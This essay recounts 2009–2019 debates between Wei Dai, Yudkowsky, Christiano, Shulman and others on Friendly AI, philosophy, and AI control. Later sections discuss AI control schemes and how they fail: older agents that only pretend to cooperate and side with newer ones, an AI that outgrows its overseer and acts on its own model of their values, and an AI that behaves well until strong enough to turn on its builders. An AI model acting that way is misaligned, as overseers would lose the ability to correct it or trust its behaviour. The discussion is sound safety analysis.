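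Yudkowsky disagreed. He said that the resolution of a simple confusion usually looks obvious in retrospect, and that if it does, colleagues who could never have found it might still recognise it. He asked whether Wei Dai meant something broader by "philosophy" than working out free will.

Wei Dai used "philosophy" to mean every problem in building a Friendly AI apart from the mathematics and the programming. His examples included how to tell moral progress from moral error, and how an agent should reason about its own place in the world. Another was Yudkowsky's "nonperson predicate", a test that would certify that a simulated being is not a person. An AI would need such a test because, if it predicted people by simulating them in great detail, it might create conscious minds and delete them when it was done.

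### What cryptographers had learned

Wei Dai drew his main evidence from his own field, cryptography. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists an attack he found in 2002 on SSH2, a protocol for secure remote login, and a 2007 paper with Ted Krovetz on the security of a hash function.

Cryptographers test a cipher by trying to break it. They also write a formal definition of "secure", which specifies what an attacker can do and what would count as a successful attack, and try to prove that a scheme meets it. The proof applies only to the attacks the definition covers. If the definition assumes an attacker who only listens to messages, a real attacker who can also send altered messages and learn something from the error replies may break the scheme even though the proof is flawless. Checking the proof again will not reveal the mistake, because it is in the definition.

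Wei Dai said that researchers had often found formal definitions of security to be wrong years later, even though hundreds of people were constantly attacking each other's ideas. He did not see how formalising Friendliness could be so much easier that one person could do it with high confidence.

The comparison is fair, but users can replace a broken protocol, while people may never get a chance to correct a superintelligent machine once it is running. However, a flawed definition of security often protects well enough for most purposes, so the analogy doesn't show that a slightly wrong definition of Friendliness would be a disaster.

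Yudkowsky partly conceded the point, agreeing that one person should not formalise Friendliness alone. Other team members would have to be able to check the work, and the team would probably want at least one high-grade cryptographer. But he did not count that work as philosophy. Of the other problems on Wei Dai's list, he expected the one about an agent's place in the world to look very obvious once solved. He thought the nonperson predicate and moral progress were unusually hard both to solve and to recognise as solved. For these, he hoped to separate all or most of the solution from the rest of the design and publish it so that outsiders could look for mistakes.

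After some recent experience with internet trolls, Yudkowsky thought nobody should ever publish an insight that helps people create conscious simulations, because some people would make the simulations suffer for fun. He admitted that this secrecy could make part of the reasoning behind the nonperson predicate hard to check in public. The predicate was also one of the two questions where he most expected a mistake to go unnoticed.

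A reader then asked how anyone knew that the characters in the computer game *The Sims* weren't persons. Another had read some of the code that controls them in the first game and found nothing in it that modelled itself, so he thought it very unlikely that they were conscious. That sounds right, but he assumed that consciousness requires a model of oneself, and a nonperson predicate would have to settle that kind of question.

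### Asking the question and answering it

Yudkowsky's concession depended on a boundary between philosophy and formalisation, and Wei Dai denied that there was one. He argued that the philosophy and the mathematics had to be done together, because only some concepts can be expressed in mathematics, and only some of those can be handled with the available methods of proof. He suspected that Yudkowsky planned to work out the concept of Friendliness alone and then have others translate it into mathematics. That division was possible in principle, he said, but the concept had to be both philosophically sound and mathematically feasible. He thought this was why the same people in cryptography usually create the new concepts, write the definitions and do the proofs.

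In Yudkowsky's experience, by contrast, the person who asks the right question has to be a first-rate philosopher with a very solid grasp of the mathematics used to state it. The people who answer it need only enough philosophy to understand afterwards why the philosopher asked that exact question. He thought everyone needs to be good at both, but a superb mathematician who is merely very good at philosophy can work under someone with the opposite strengths.

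This may be an efficient way to get answers, but it's a weak way to catch mistakes, because it's easier to understand why somebody asked a question than to notice that he should have asked a different one. The history of updateless decision theory partly supports each of them. Wei Dai published the first version in August 2009, and its failure with the two copies looks obvious in retrospect, as Yudkowsky would expect. But Wei Dai, who had posed the question and written the formula, took six months to publish the counterexample.

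Wei Dai also took his model of a good check from cryptography. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (May 2012), he considered an argument he understood to be common at the institute, that even if building a Friendly AI currently looked too dangerous, that estimate might be wrong, so a team should investigate seriously before anyone gave up. He found this reasonable, but thought the investigation would itself be risky if the investigators weren't fully rational. They might overrate their abilities, refuse to abandon years of theoretical work, or grow attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers. If most of them voted to stop, the dissenters could leave and start their own project, taking the dangerous knowledge with them.

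One reader suggested hiring people solely to find fault, like the software testers at NASA who have a semi-antagonistic relationship with the programmers. Wei Dai preferred the way the open cryptographic community chooses its standard algorithms. Dozens of teams submit competing designs, which the other teams and the rest of the research community then attack. He doubted that any organisation building a Friendly AI would have the people or the money for this. Another reader pointed out that a team with few safeguards needs less money and works faster, so it would probably finish first.

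The thread also contained a way to estimate the number of undetected errors. A publisher gives the same text to two proofreaders, who work separately. Suppose the first finds x errors that the second missed, the second finds y that the first missed, and both find another m. The simplest estimate of the number that both missed is xy/m. If x is 12, y is 10 and m is 40, about three errors remain.

The formula assumes that one reader's oversights are independent of the other's. Another comment quoted Hatton, a software engineer, who reported in 1997 that independent programmers tend to make certain kinds of mistakes in common. He still concluded that several average versions of a program were better than one good version. Philosophers who had learned the subject from Yudkowsky's essays would probably share some of his blind spots too. A team with only one philosopher can't make even this flawed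 estimate, because it has no second list to compare.

### The argument from philosophy's record

On 28 August 2013, ten days before the workshop, Wei Dai turned this worry into a general argument in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*. ("FAI" stands for Friendly AI.) He began with Shulman's remark about very high standards of proof. Any design for a Friendly AI, he argued, makes many philosophical assumptions, some of them implicit. Many of these may become permanent governing principles of a new reality, and so the last word on their subjects whether anyone likes it or not. Philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction, but they have fully solved virtually no significant problem, in the sense of agreeing that an idea could be the last word. He asked what the point was of aiming for the required standard now if a future team was therefore very unlikely to reach it.

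He had mostly ignored earlier debates about the outside view, because they were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen. Past experience can't rule one out, and even a small chance would justify much more preparation than anyone was making. A small chance of having the right philosophy doesn't justify switching on a machine in the same way, because a machine with the wrong philosophy would do harm.

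Wei Dai applied Yudkowsky's own rule that the outside view works best on problems that resemble each other in their causes, where people tend to be too optimistic and unforeseen troubles are common. Wei Dai asked whether anyone thought this rule was wrong or did not apply. Muehlhauser had recommended using several reference classes (groups of similar past cases), weighting them by relevance and then adjusting the result for the details of the case. Wei Dai found this advice harder to apply. He asked readers which other classes to use, and what a team could know about its own work that would justify overriding philosophy's record.

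The first objection was that the record is biased. When people solve a philosophical problem, they usually stop calling it philosophy and assign it to a science, so only the unsolved problems are still called philosophy. A reader answered with a passage from the philosopher David Chalmers, who had anticipated the objection. A 2009 survey asked about a thousand professional philosophers for their views on thirty important questions, and on the major ones they typically split between 50–50 and 70–30. Chalmers wrote that, to be fair to philosophy, one would have to ask people in 1611, 1711 and so on what the big questions were, see how far later generations agreed on the answers, and do the same for mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. He predicted that the surveys would show much less convergence in philosophy. Nobody had done them, so this was an informed guess.

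Wei Dai's own reply was more useful. He argued that the problems that left philosophy were generally those where people could verify a proposed solution by checking a proof or running an experiment. The problems in designing a Friendly AI didn't seem to be of that kind, so he could infer little about them from the successes elsewhere. The objector answered that nobody can tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easy. For example, cognitive science would be even harder than it is if the brain were merely a conduit for the soul.

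That is a good reason for a researcher to try, but it doesn't help a team that already has an answer and must decide whether to rely on it. Such a team can usually tell whether it has a way to test the answer, even if it can't predict whether someone will invent one in a hundred years.

### Short answers and other people's failures

Yudkowsky thought the key question might be what makes philosophy hard. Predicting a protein's shape is hard because the answer is complicated, but he expected the true answer to a philosophical problem to fit on a page or less once somebody had cleared away the confusion.

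Wei Dai replied that the length of an answer has little to do with its difficulty. The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The answer is yes or no, but the question is hard. If Yudkowsky meant that the justification would also fit on a page, Wei Dai disagreed. A mathematician can justify an answer to P versus NP with a proof, but Wei Dai didn't think anyone knew how to justify a philosophical answer. In his view, people can only gain confidence in an idea slowly, by trying and failing to find flaws in it or a better alternative. This takes time and criticism from others, and a philosopher working alone to a deadline has little of either.

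Yudkowsky had implied in a private message that he had found the true answers to several old problems. Wei Dai accepted his answer to whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound, because it seemed to be the standard one among philosophers. He had strong reservations about two others, on free will and the nature of truth. He also recalled that Yudkowsky often used to say he had solved metaethics, the question of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Wei Dai had found that solution totally unsatisfying and written several posts explaining why. He had also published objections to Yudkowsky's views on utilitarianism and personal identity.

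This showed that a careful reader who shared most of Yudkowsky's assumptions could study his answers and not find them obvious in retrospect, though it did not show that he was wrong. Yudkowsky had proposed to rely on whether answers seemed obvious in retrospect as the test.

Yudkowsky also rejected the comparison with philosophers. Those who could not agree about free will seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures", who thought, talked and approached problems in ways he would never consider, so he inferred little about his own prospects from their failures. He would be nervous, however, if Gary Drescher had solved free will in the same way he had and then spent decades on a nonperson predicate using the methods Yudkowsky meant to use. This would worry him even though Drescher was only one person and Yudkowsky intended to surpass him.

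Muehlhauser had made a fuller case for this in *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline* (2011). Yudkowsky had made most of his philosophical progress by himself, to solve problems in AI, and only afterwards looked up which standard position was closest to his own. Many philosophers who share his scientific outlook have no training in cognitive science or AI. Muehlhauser thought they needed cognitive science to understand how the brain, their only tool, works, and AI to keep their concepts clear, because nobody can program a confused concept.

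Working on AI is good protection against vagueness, but not against precise mistakes. A programmer can write a clear goal that is wrong, as in Yudkowsky's own example of the machine that makes people smile.

Wei Dai suggested people Yudkowsky respected for the reference class, including the inventors of utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction. Each of these ideas once looked very good, but its inventors missed problems that other people found later. Solomonoff induction, for example, predicts the future by considering every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and giving more weight to the shorter ones, so it gives no weight to a universe whose laws no program can reproduce. Wei Dai also asked whether Yudkowsky counted him, since he had independently reached some of the same ideas in decision theory, and whether Yudkowsky would be less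 confident if Drescher disagreed with several of his views. These questions were pointed because neither Wei Dai nor Drescher was sure of the approach to decisions on which TDT rests.

I put more weight on these cases than on the general record of philosophy, because they involve the kind of formal, mathematical work that MIRI admired.

Yudkowsky was unsure what Wei Dai's objection was. He thought it was mostly that Wei Dai was more impressed than he was by the supposed unsolvability of the problems. He also considered that Wei Dai might agree the problems were ultimately simple but think it unreasonable to attempt them with the fate of the world at stake. Wei Dai said he was afraid that Yudkowsky would solve the problems incorrectly while thinking he had solved them correctly, not that Yudkowsky would fail and waste his donors' money.

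An exchange from earlier that August, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013), had dealt with the chance of plain failure. Yudkowsky argued there that people talk themselves out of trying things because the outside view makes it seem immodest to stand out from one's reference class. He preferred to stay engaged with the problem and work out the odds after succeeding. He pointed to two of his own unlikely successes. He had played an imprisoned AI in the AI-Box Experiment and persuaded people, over text chat, to let him out. He had also written a hugely popular Harry Potter story and used it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are fair answers to somebody who says that a thing can't be done, but they don't address Wei Dai's worry, which was about work where, unlike in these two cases, Yudkowsky couldn't see whether he had succeeded.

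In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* (2012), Wei Dai concluded that he couldn't trust any of the critics of Friendly AI, himself included, and that Yudkowsky's side was not much better at reasoning its way to the right conclusion.

### Christiano's challenge

Christiano, who disagreed with Yudkowsky on many of these points, questioned the premise Yudkowsky and Wei Dai shared, that a good outcome depends on solving hard philosophical problems. He asked Wei Dai to name one such problem where feedback is impossible, and to explain why people had to resolve it before human-level AI arrived.

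Wei Dai said he couldn't give just one example, because the answer depended on the design. He thought several designs were possible, each with its own hard philosophical problems.

Christiano had sketched two machines. One would pursue the outcomes that people would have pursued if they had thought for longer, and the other would leave its owners in control so that they could make further choices later. He thought that whether such a machine followed our wishes was an empirical question. It was hard to test, but he didn't think questions like that had proved especially difficult. Wei Dai offered a counterexample. What security holes a program contains is also an empirical question that is hard to test, and it gave him little reason for optimism. He also thought that both sketches raised philosophical questions, because somebody would have to decide what counts as having "thought longer" or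 "remaining in control", and a powerful AI would inevitably influence its owners' options and choices.

Christiano replied that people can achieve something without defining it formally, and that even if nobody built an AI, they would still have to accept some way of reflecting on and changing their views. Wei Dai agreed that the questions would still exist, but said people would then have much more time for them and so a much better chance of getting them right.

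Christiano's general argument was that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, so it is unlikely that all of them require the same impossible step. He wanted some evidence for Wei Dai's pessimism besides intuition and a few unrepresentative examples. On this point Wei Dai had the weaker case. He was making a claim about every possible design after looking only at those that people had imagined so far. Still, leaving "control" undefined doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. The owners then have to judge informally whether they are still in control, and they could misjudge it without noticing. (Wei Dai's other ground for pessimism, that careful developers would lose out to careless ones, led to a separate argument between the two.)

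### Why MIRI seldom answered

At first, Christiano was the only person with ties to MIRI who replied to *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, which Wei Dai had not written for him. Wei Dai publicly wondered why people at MIRI so often failed to respond to his criticisms of their strategy.

Muehlhauser, speaking for himself, said that explaining strategic choices takes an enormous amount of time. His example was *Superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom was then finishing. He said the book covered perhaps a tenth of what insiders considered the basics of AI risk. It would still take Bostrom about two and a half years, with hundreds of hours of help from others, even though he was better suited to writing it than anyone at MIRI.

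Wei Dai called this a generic excuse, reasonable for dismissing comments from people who had little idea what they were talking about. But he already shared most of MIRI's assumptions, and each of his posts dealt with only one or two points of disagreement. If his criticisms weren't worth answering, he didn't see whose would be. Muehlhauser then asked which discussions he most wanted MIRI to continue. Yudkowsky had joined in by then, so Wei Dai was satisfied with the response to this post and named two others. Muehlhauser replied to both and offered to resume any discussion that MIRI had dropped too soon.

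One reader gave a different reason for his silence. He agreed that Wei Dai had identified a real problem but didn't think talking about it would help yet. He thought MIRI would have to try several strategies and see which looked promising, and that its current effort to interest academic mathematicians was already an alternative to the small team. Wei Dai had understood that effort as preparation for the small team, because it enlarged the pool of recruits and gave outsiders the problems that Yudkowsky considered safe to share. If the small team was a bad idea, Wei Dai couldn't see what the mathematics was for. He would rather have MIRI train people in AI safety generally, or push for regulation.

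The longest exchange with Muehlhauser took place around the start of September, under the older post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*. Muehlhauser believed that Yudkowsky, Shulman and Bostrom had already considered most of the ideas in Wei Dai's strategic posts. Discussion at MIRI's strategy meetings quickly turned to arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more and that, as far as Muehlhauser knew, nobody had written down. Wei Dai asked whether he was alone in finding this crazy. If only two or three people had thought deeply about the subject and they didn't publish, others would have to retrace their steps. Outsiders also couldn't check the reasoning behind MIRI's decisions.

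Muehlhauser agreed with Wei Dai and said he had tried many times to get the material written. He said that paying Yudkowsky and Shulman more would not make them write faster, and that paying other people to interview them had mostly failed unless he did the interviews himself. They also had other valuable work. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, for example, was by then the most common answer when Muehlhauser asked new donors and workshop participants how they had found MIRI.

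Wei Dai did win a small correction. MIRI's published strategy for 2013 had questioned the value of writing more explanatory material, which conflicted with Muehlhauser's complaint that so much remained unwritten. Muehlhauser agreed and changed the text to question only the value of the kind of material MIRI could easily pay for. He also promised to post some quick, unpolished thoughts on one strategic question and see what came of it.

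The time it takes to write is a less convincing explanation for MIRI's silence here, because Wei Dai was asking about the condition Shulman had set for the whole project, and a short answer would have been enough to start with. It is a good explanation for MIRI's silence on most other subjects.

### Did the mathematics bring AI closer?

Wei Dai wanted an answer soon because he thought MIRI's research was already doing harm. If its work on decision theory and on machines that reason about themselves was useful for AI in general, publishing it would help somebody build a dangerous system sooner, leaving less time for alternatives such as improving human intelligence. One reader doubted this because the work on self-reference seemed much more relevant to keeping a machine's goals stable than to making it intelligent.

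Christiano suggested judging a project by comparing how much sooner it makes serious safety work start with how much sooner it makes advanced AI arrive. If safety work starts two years sooner and AI arrives one year sooner, the ratio is two, and researchers gain a year of preparation. Any ratio above one gains them some time. Christiano had once thought that 1.1 would be a big win, but a very short discussion with Shulman had persuaded him to ask for more. He now tentatively approved of a ratio of two and considered ten a clear win. He suspected that Wei Dai would object at any ratio. Wei Dai named no ratio in his reply, but he found it hard to see how anyone could speed up safety work enough to keep pace with careless developers. Neither had a measurement of MIRI's actual ratio.

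Muehlhauser thought it unlikely that a non-profit would meaningfully speed up AI. He had always expected Friendly AI to be extremely hard and to need enormous resources, including far more thorough scrutiny of philosophical arguments than philosophy departments provide. Even so, he asked whether Wei Dai wouldn't prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort to one with 40.

Wei Dai wasn't sure. An AI that is indifferent to people might use up the world to make paperclips. An AI whose goals are almost right could be worse, because a small error in describing what people value might produce a machine that maximises suffering. More effort could then lead to a worse outcome, by bringing a team close to the right goals without reaching them. Muehlhauser accepted that this was possible, but wanted to know how much more likely such a near miss became if somebody tried to build a Friendly AI, and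 how much of that risk was worth accepting. He expected to learn more about this by working on Friendly AI than from any other research, though he admitted the work had so far produced very little strategic information. Wei Dai thought this was a very expensive way to learn it.

Muehlhauser asked whether the real worry was that MIRI would become so committed to its plan that it couldn't change course. He didn't believe that even Yudkowsky would go ahead with a design if the evidence of danger kept growing. Wei Dai was less confident of that, but he worried more about everyone else. MIRI was getting talented people interested in problems that it considered safe to discuss in public, and their papers would attract others who cared only about the technical puzzles. Some might find that their problem depended on a question about how to make AI more capable, and switch to that. Wei Dai asked how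 MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the work was too dangerous.

Muehlhauser said he understood the concern. Wei Dai was due in Berkeley for the workshop within days, and Yudkowsky had suggested that the three of them talk about it then. Wei Dai agreed, but warned that Yudkowsky was much better than him at arguing in real time, and asked Muehlhauser to keep this in mind if the conversation turned out one-sided.

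MIRI's plan had not changed six weeks after the workshop. In the conversation published by Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei that he had moved MIRI from strategy to technical research partly because technical problems attracted more brilliant people and more attention from academics. Other groups had by then taken over much of the strategic work. He also said, as he had told Wei Dai, that he expected people to find out how common near misses were only by trying to build the systems, not "from a philosopher's chair".

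## Three ways to build an AI while philosophy is unsolved, 2012–2013

Wei Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (July 2013) describes three ways an AI's builders could handle unsolved philosophical problems. They can solve the problems first and program in the answers, have the AI consult the minds of human philosophers, or work out what philosophical reasoning is and program that. A real design might combine these. He doubted that anyone could get the philosophy right with high confidence using any of these approaches until people became significantly smarter.

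Wei Dai put "Friendliness" in quotation marks because he thought MIRI was aiming at something more demanding, an AI that minimises "astronomical waste". He used Bostrom's phrase loosely to mean all the value that would be lost if the future went less well than it could. One commenter rejected this goal because he leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. Wei Dai replied that an AI built to prevent astronomical suffering would face the same philosophical questions.

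The AI needs a complete moral philosophy to know which arrangements of matter are worth bringing about, and that depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. Without sound decision theory, epistemology and philosophy of mathematics, it could go on making bad decisions forever. Some critics of MIRI said nobody yet knew which problems a Friendly AI team would have to solve. Wei Dai suspected they were thinking of a different task, keeping a particular AI from causing a disaster, where the problems do depend on which AI people build. He thought a team that can choose what to build could already see most of the kinds of problems it would face, and that they looked superhumanly difficult.

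One of them is which beings count morally. A machine with power over a planet will affect vast numbers of insects. It may also train other programs by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour through positive or negative feedback. Wei Dai raised the possibility that the negative feedback is itself morally bad.

### Writing in the answers

Wei Dai used the term "Normative AI" for an AI with the answers to philosophical questions programmed in. Its builders would define which beings count morally. "Whatever can suffer" would not be enough, because the definition must also specify which physical processes are suffering, whether in an insect's nerves or in a computer. If the builders succeed, the AI has no philosophy left to do on the subject, and outsiders can examine the definition before anyone switches the AI on.

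Philosophers have made slow progress on some of these questions over centuries, so the builders will probably not manage it. They would also have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might meet before the end of the universe. Wei Dai could foresee some, such as those that arise when agents can be copied, including whether a thousand identical copies of a being count morally a thousand times or once. Another is a radical change in the AI's ontology, its basic account of what exists. Suppose the builders define suffering in terms of particles, and the AI then discovers a deeper physics without particles. It would have to choose the nearest equivalent without instructions for doing so. A team can try to prepare for these two problems, but not for ones it hasn't thought of.

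### Asking a philosopher

The builders could instead give the AI a way of getting answers. A "Black-Box Metaphilosophical AI" uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to solve its philosophical problems, so the builders don't need to understand what "doing philosophy" is. It has no built-in theory of which beings count morally, so it works out what the philosophers would conclude about insects if they thought about them for long enough, and acts on that. It does the same for problems the builders didn't foresee. Wei Dai put Christiano's version of "indirect normativity" in this category, since it defines the AI's goal through what a person would decide after long reflection.

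It is hard to test or debug something you don't understand. If the machine reports that insects don't count, that could be the philosophers' considered view or the result of a bug in its model of them, and the builders can't easily tell which. Wei Dai was also worried about the order of events. These designs seemed to need superhuman power before they could solve their philosophical problems. Nobody could then test them safely, and he didn't see why such an AI wouldn't cause a disaster before it became philosophically competent. It might, for example, train billions of programs with negative feedback while building its model of the philosophers, and learn only afterwards that they would have forbidden it. (The philosophers' own values might also become corrupted, which Wei Dai treated as a separate danger.)

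One commenter thought a different black box would avoid most of this. Whole brain emulation would run a detailed copy of a person's brain as software. The builders would put a research team of emulated people inside a program and define the AI's goal as whatever that program eventually outputs. The AI could start without knowing what its goal was. It would still protect the program from outside threats, because it could not achieve the goal otherwise, and the people inside could take as long as they liked to consider the question of insects.

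Wei Dai asked how anyone could get something so complicated right on the first try. The commenter answered that the builders could test the parts separately. The box would contain only people, whom they could test in the usual way once the emulation technology existed. They could test the AI on simpler boxes they already understood. Wei Dai then realised he had misread the proposal, because he had assumed the AI would develop the emulation technology itself. He still objected to the timing. He found it fairly convincing that somebody would build a brain-inspired AI or a crude emulation before anyone could copy a brain faithfully, in which case a Friendly AI that waited for emulation would come too late.

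### Programming philosophy itself

To build a "White-Box Metaphilosophical AI", the builders would need to understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. The program would produce arguments about which beings count, look for objections and weigh them, without containing a verdict on insects or a model of a philosopher. Its builders would understand each step. Wei Dai thought this might be the most promising approach. Few people had tried to solve metaphilosophy, so there was no strong evidence that it was superhumanly hard. But he saw no progress and no clear hint of how to proceed, so he wasn't optimistic.

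A commenter doubted that this was a separate option, and gave the example of the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. It holds that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one that is far larger and in which every life is barely worth living. Most people who hear this look for a way out because it offends their values, though no rule of logic requires it. A program that had only rules of inference would accept the conclusion. The commenter argued that philosophy in general consists of finding out what we value, so anyone who wants to program it must either understand human values already, as in a Normative AI, or borrow them from people, as in a black box.

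The same thing happens with the argument that insects matter more than people because they feel a little and there are a great many of them. One reader will take this as a discovery and another as proof that a premise is wrong. The commenter is right that logic alone won't decide between them. But a program could treat people's reactions as evidence without first having a full theory of their values. It would need a rule for when a reaction should give way to an argument, since people have also felt strongly that slaves or foreigners didn't count. Nobody in the discussion had such a rule. The commenter suggested finding out which learning mechanisms evolution gave people, and for what purposes, and building similar ones into the machine.

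Christiano thought the builders might not need any of the three approaches. He thought the list made sense for a formally defined AI that would take permanent control of the world, but he had seen no strong argument that people had to design one soon. The best argument he knew was that AI might go from ordinary to vastly superhuman very quickly, and he put the probability of that at less than 10 per cent. Even then, he thought people could quite likely work around the problem, particularly by building AIs that stayed under their owners' control. Wei Dai said he wouldn't trust even himself with a superintelligent AI. He also thought that once everyone had an obedient one, competition would leave less time for philosophy than before.

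### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2012 LessWrong comment, Yudkowsky had expressed scepticism about any proposal to make an AI solve a philosophical problem that its programmers didn't know how to solve. He thought it very unreliable to claim that a computation would output the right answer if you had no idea how to reach that answer yourself, though he didn't call the approach impossible in principle.

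His reason was that philosophical problems are problems "because we don't know what procedure will output the right answer", not because they are clear questions that need more calculation than one brain can do. He thought that if people knew the procedure, they could probably work out the answer themselves with fairly little computing power. He asked readers to imagine somebody who claims to have written a program that will solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of processor time.

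A programmer who made the same claim about insects would have to explain why the program's output bears on whether insects matter. If she could explain that, she would already have much of a theory of which beings matter.

The objection seems to count against Yudkowsky's own plan. The machine he proposed in 2004 would extrapolate people's wishes, including what they would want done about insects, which he didn't know himself. He could reply that a programmer may delegate a moral question once she understands what it means, and he believed he understood this one. On that reading, he was objecting only to people who hope the computer will clear up their confusion for them.

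Wei Dai took the opposite view, and gave his reasons most fully in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He wrote that because philosophy is so slow, people have used it to find methods rather than individual answers. They developed philosophy of science to avoid philosophising about every scientific question, and decision theory to avoid philosophising about every decision. He proposed to do the same for philosophy.

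A reader objected, much as Yudkowsky had, that anybody who believes running computation X will solve problem Y must already know a great deal about Y or its class of problems. The reader added that people find walking easy and programming a robot to walk hard, so specifying philosophy should be harder than doing it. Wei Dai replied that a class of problems can be easier to understand than one of its members. For example, a programmer with a good decision theory could write an AI that solves a complicated decision problem she barely understands. In response to the walking comparison, he said that people already know how to do philosophy but do it very slowly.

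Wei Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed about why philosophy is slow. Yudkowsky thought people lacked the procedure for it, while Wei Dai suspected that they had one but that it took an enormous number of steps. In the 2019 post, he compared philosophy to a computer that may keep revising its output. The output eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell whether it already has. If philosophy works like this, a faster machine would help a great deal, contrary to what Yudkowsky expected, but it couldn't determine whether its current answer about insects was final.

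Wei Dai is right that people can trust a method before they have its answers. Somebody who knows long division will trust a program to divide two numbers she has never seen. But she trusts the method because she can check other cases by multiplying back. Wei Dai's own example, decision theory, is less reassuring. His first version of UDT was precise and plausible, and he discovered its fault only by trying it on two copies of an agent, where anybody could see that they shouldn't both end up with nothing. A method for deciding which beings count needs test cases like that, and there are few that everyone accepts. Forethought's later *Can AI do philosophy?* points out that people know many things they can't directly verify. This is a good reason to think an AI could be competent at philosophy, but it doesn't give builders a way to confirm that theirs is.

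### Can a powerful machine lack philosophical ability?

The builders could ignore all this if any sufficiently intelligent machine became a good philosopher by itself. Wei Dai mentioned the possibility in his post, but he saw no way to be confident of it ahead of time. He argued about it with Shulman in the August 2013 thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*

Shulman thought that AI itself could do most of the safety work. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build the AI in less than 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs that were not very superhuman, running 1,200 times as fast, should do it in less than a month. At that speed, 50 years of thinking takes about 15 days. People could keep such AIs in check because designers can alter an AI's desires, test copies of it and read its internal states.

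Wei Dai answered that it was easy to imagine powerful machines, similar to AIXI, that couldn't solve philosophical problems. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It would learn whatever about insects helped it predict what it sees and earn reward, but it would have no reason to consider whether insects matter. Wei Dai allowed that perhaps nobody could build an AI of roughly human ability that lacked human philosophical ability, but he didn't think it was safe to assume so.

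Shulman replied that a restrained system of this kind could predict human philosophical judgements, and that accurate predictions would be "close enough". Wei Dai asked whether he meant questions such as what Yudkowsky would conclude about second-order logic after thinking about it undisturbed for 100 years. He argued that a machine that could answer this through general intelligence alone, without a programmed solution to metaphilosophy, would very likely be strongly superintelligent in many other fields, and so highly dangerous.

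Shulman had smaller tasks in mind for the AIs, such as producing a proof that a computer can check or predicting how useful a researcher would find each of ten papers after reading it. Wei Dai said that people would still be doing a large part of the work, perhaps most of the philosophy, and he didn't see how they could finish in a month. Shulman suggested chaining many small tasks together, running them in parallel and having the systems check each other, with people inspecting a random sample. Wei Dai thought this looked quite risky, since fitting 50 years of work into a month would leave very little time for inspection. He also expected such AIs to be better at technical problems than at predicting philosophical judgements, so they would do more to make AI powerful than to make it Friendly.

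Shulman agreed that such a skew would make things worse. But he said people could still use the technical skill to develop brain emulation, write software that detects unintended behaviour, or build AIs with more aptitude for philosophy. He accepted that whether there was time for this depended partly on international cooperation.

Shulman's method is convincing for the mathematical part of the work, where a computer can reject a bad proof, but much less convincing for the question about insects. No one in the thread explained how to divide that question into small pieces with checkable answers, and predicting which papers a researcher will find useful isn't the same as predicting which ones are right. Wei Dai had already complained that "AI control", a phrase Shulman and Christiano had begun to use, suggested an engineering problem that people could solve by gradual improvements, when he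 thought most of the difficulty was philosophical.

### What tests on a weak machine can show

Wei Dai preferred a programmed philosopher partly because its builders could test it safely. They could start it with little computing power, add more slowly and watch whether its philosophy improved as they did. If its arguments about insects overlooked an obvious objection, they could find and fix the fault in the program while the machine was still far too weak to outsmart them.

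He didn't think this would work for an AI that relies on predicting a person's considered judgement. A weak version can't model the person well, so its answers would be useless and would give no hint of how safe a stronger version would be. A version strong enough to model the person might go out of control because of a bug.

A commenter who had written up two designs of this kind disagreed. In one, the AI answers questions by predicting what a human overseer would ultimately judge. In the other, it learns by reinforcement, and its reward depends on how the overseer evaluates its actions. The commenter admitted that the question-answering system was hard to test, but thought that the reinforcement learner could work with abilities at or below human level.

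Wei Dai replied that a human in the AI's place would have an unfair advantage, because the human could imagine being the overseer and use their own philosophical ability. An AI without that ability would have to model the overseer's philosophical ability from scratch, which seemed to Wei Dai a superhuman feat.

The designer then asked him to imagine that he was the AI and that the overseer was a superintelligent alien with very different values. He could serve the alien nearly as well as if he shared its values, by acquiring resources, keeping it safe and in control of them, and doing nothing it would find terrible. Wei Dai agreed that he would probably do this while he was no smarter than the alien. But if the alien came to trust him and raised his abilities above its own, he might decide that his model of its values was now as good a guide as the alien itself, and that he could get more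 done by using the resources directly. If the model was wrong on a detail, the result could be disastrous, and the alien could have learned very little about this risk from his earlier good behaviour.

The designer answered that such a jump need not happen in one step. Each new version of an AI follows one that is nearly as clever, so the builders are safe if the older version can notice a flaw before the newer one can exploit it. For example, an agent might give an answer containing malicious code that takes over the computer and gives the agent a high reward. A slightly weaker agent that had helped design the system would probably have foreseen this. The builders could also have an equally intelligent agent screen the answers, with its own output limited to "possible exploit" or "not a possible exploit". This protection fails if the older agents have only been pretending to cooperate and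 then side with the newer one. The designer saw no reason to expect the reinforcement learner to do that.

Wei Dai could not point to a specific flaw, but he expected that failures of systems with great computing power could easily be catastrophic, and he distrusted theoretical arguments that a particular design was an exception. He would give a black-box AI superhuman capabilities only if time was short, for instance because of a race. The designer asked why this general distrust should count against black boxes more than anything else. To the designer, normative AI looked like the worst option because it has to work in situations nobody anticipated. If the builders make a mistake in its goals, it will also generally behave well until it is strong enough to turn on them. White-box AI seemed to fall somewhere in between. With no time pressure, the designer would have people think without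 any AI, perhaps for a very long time.

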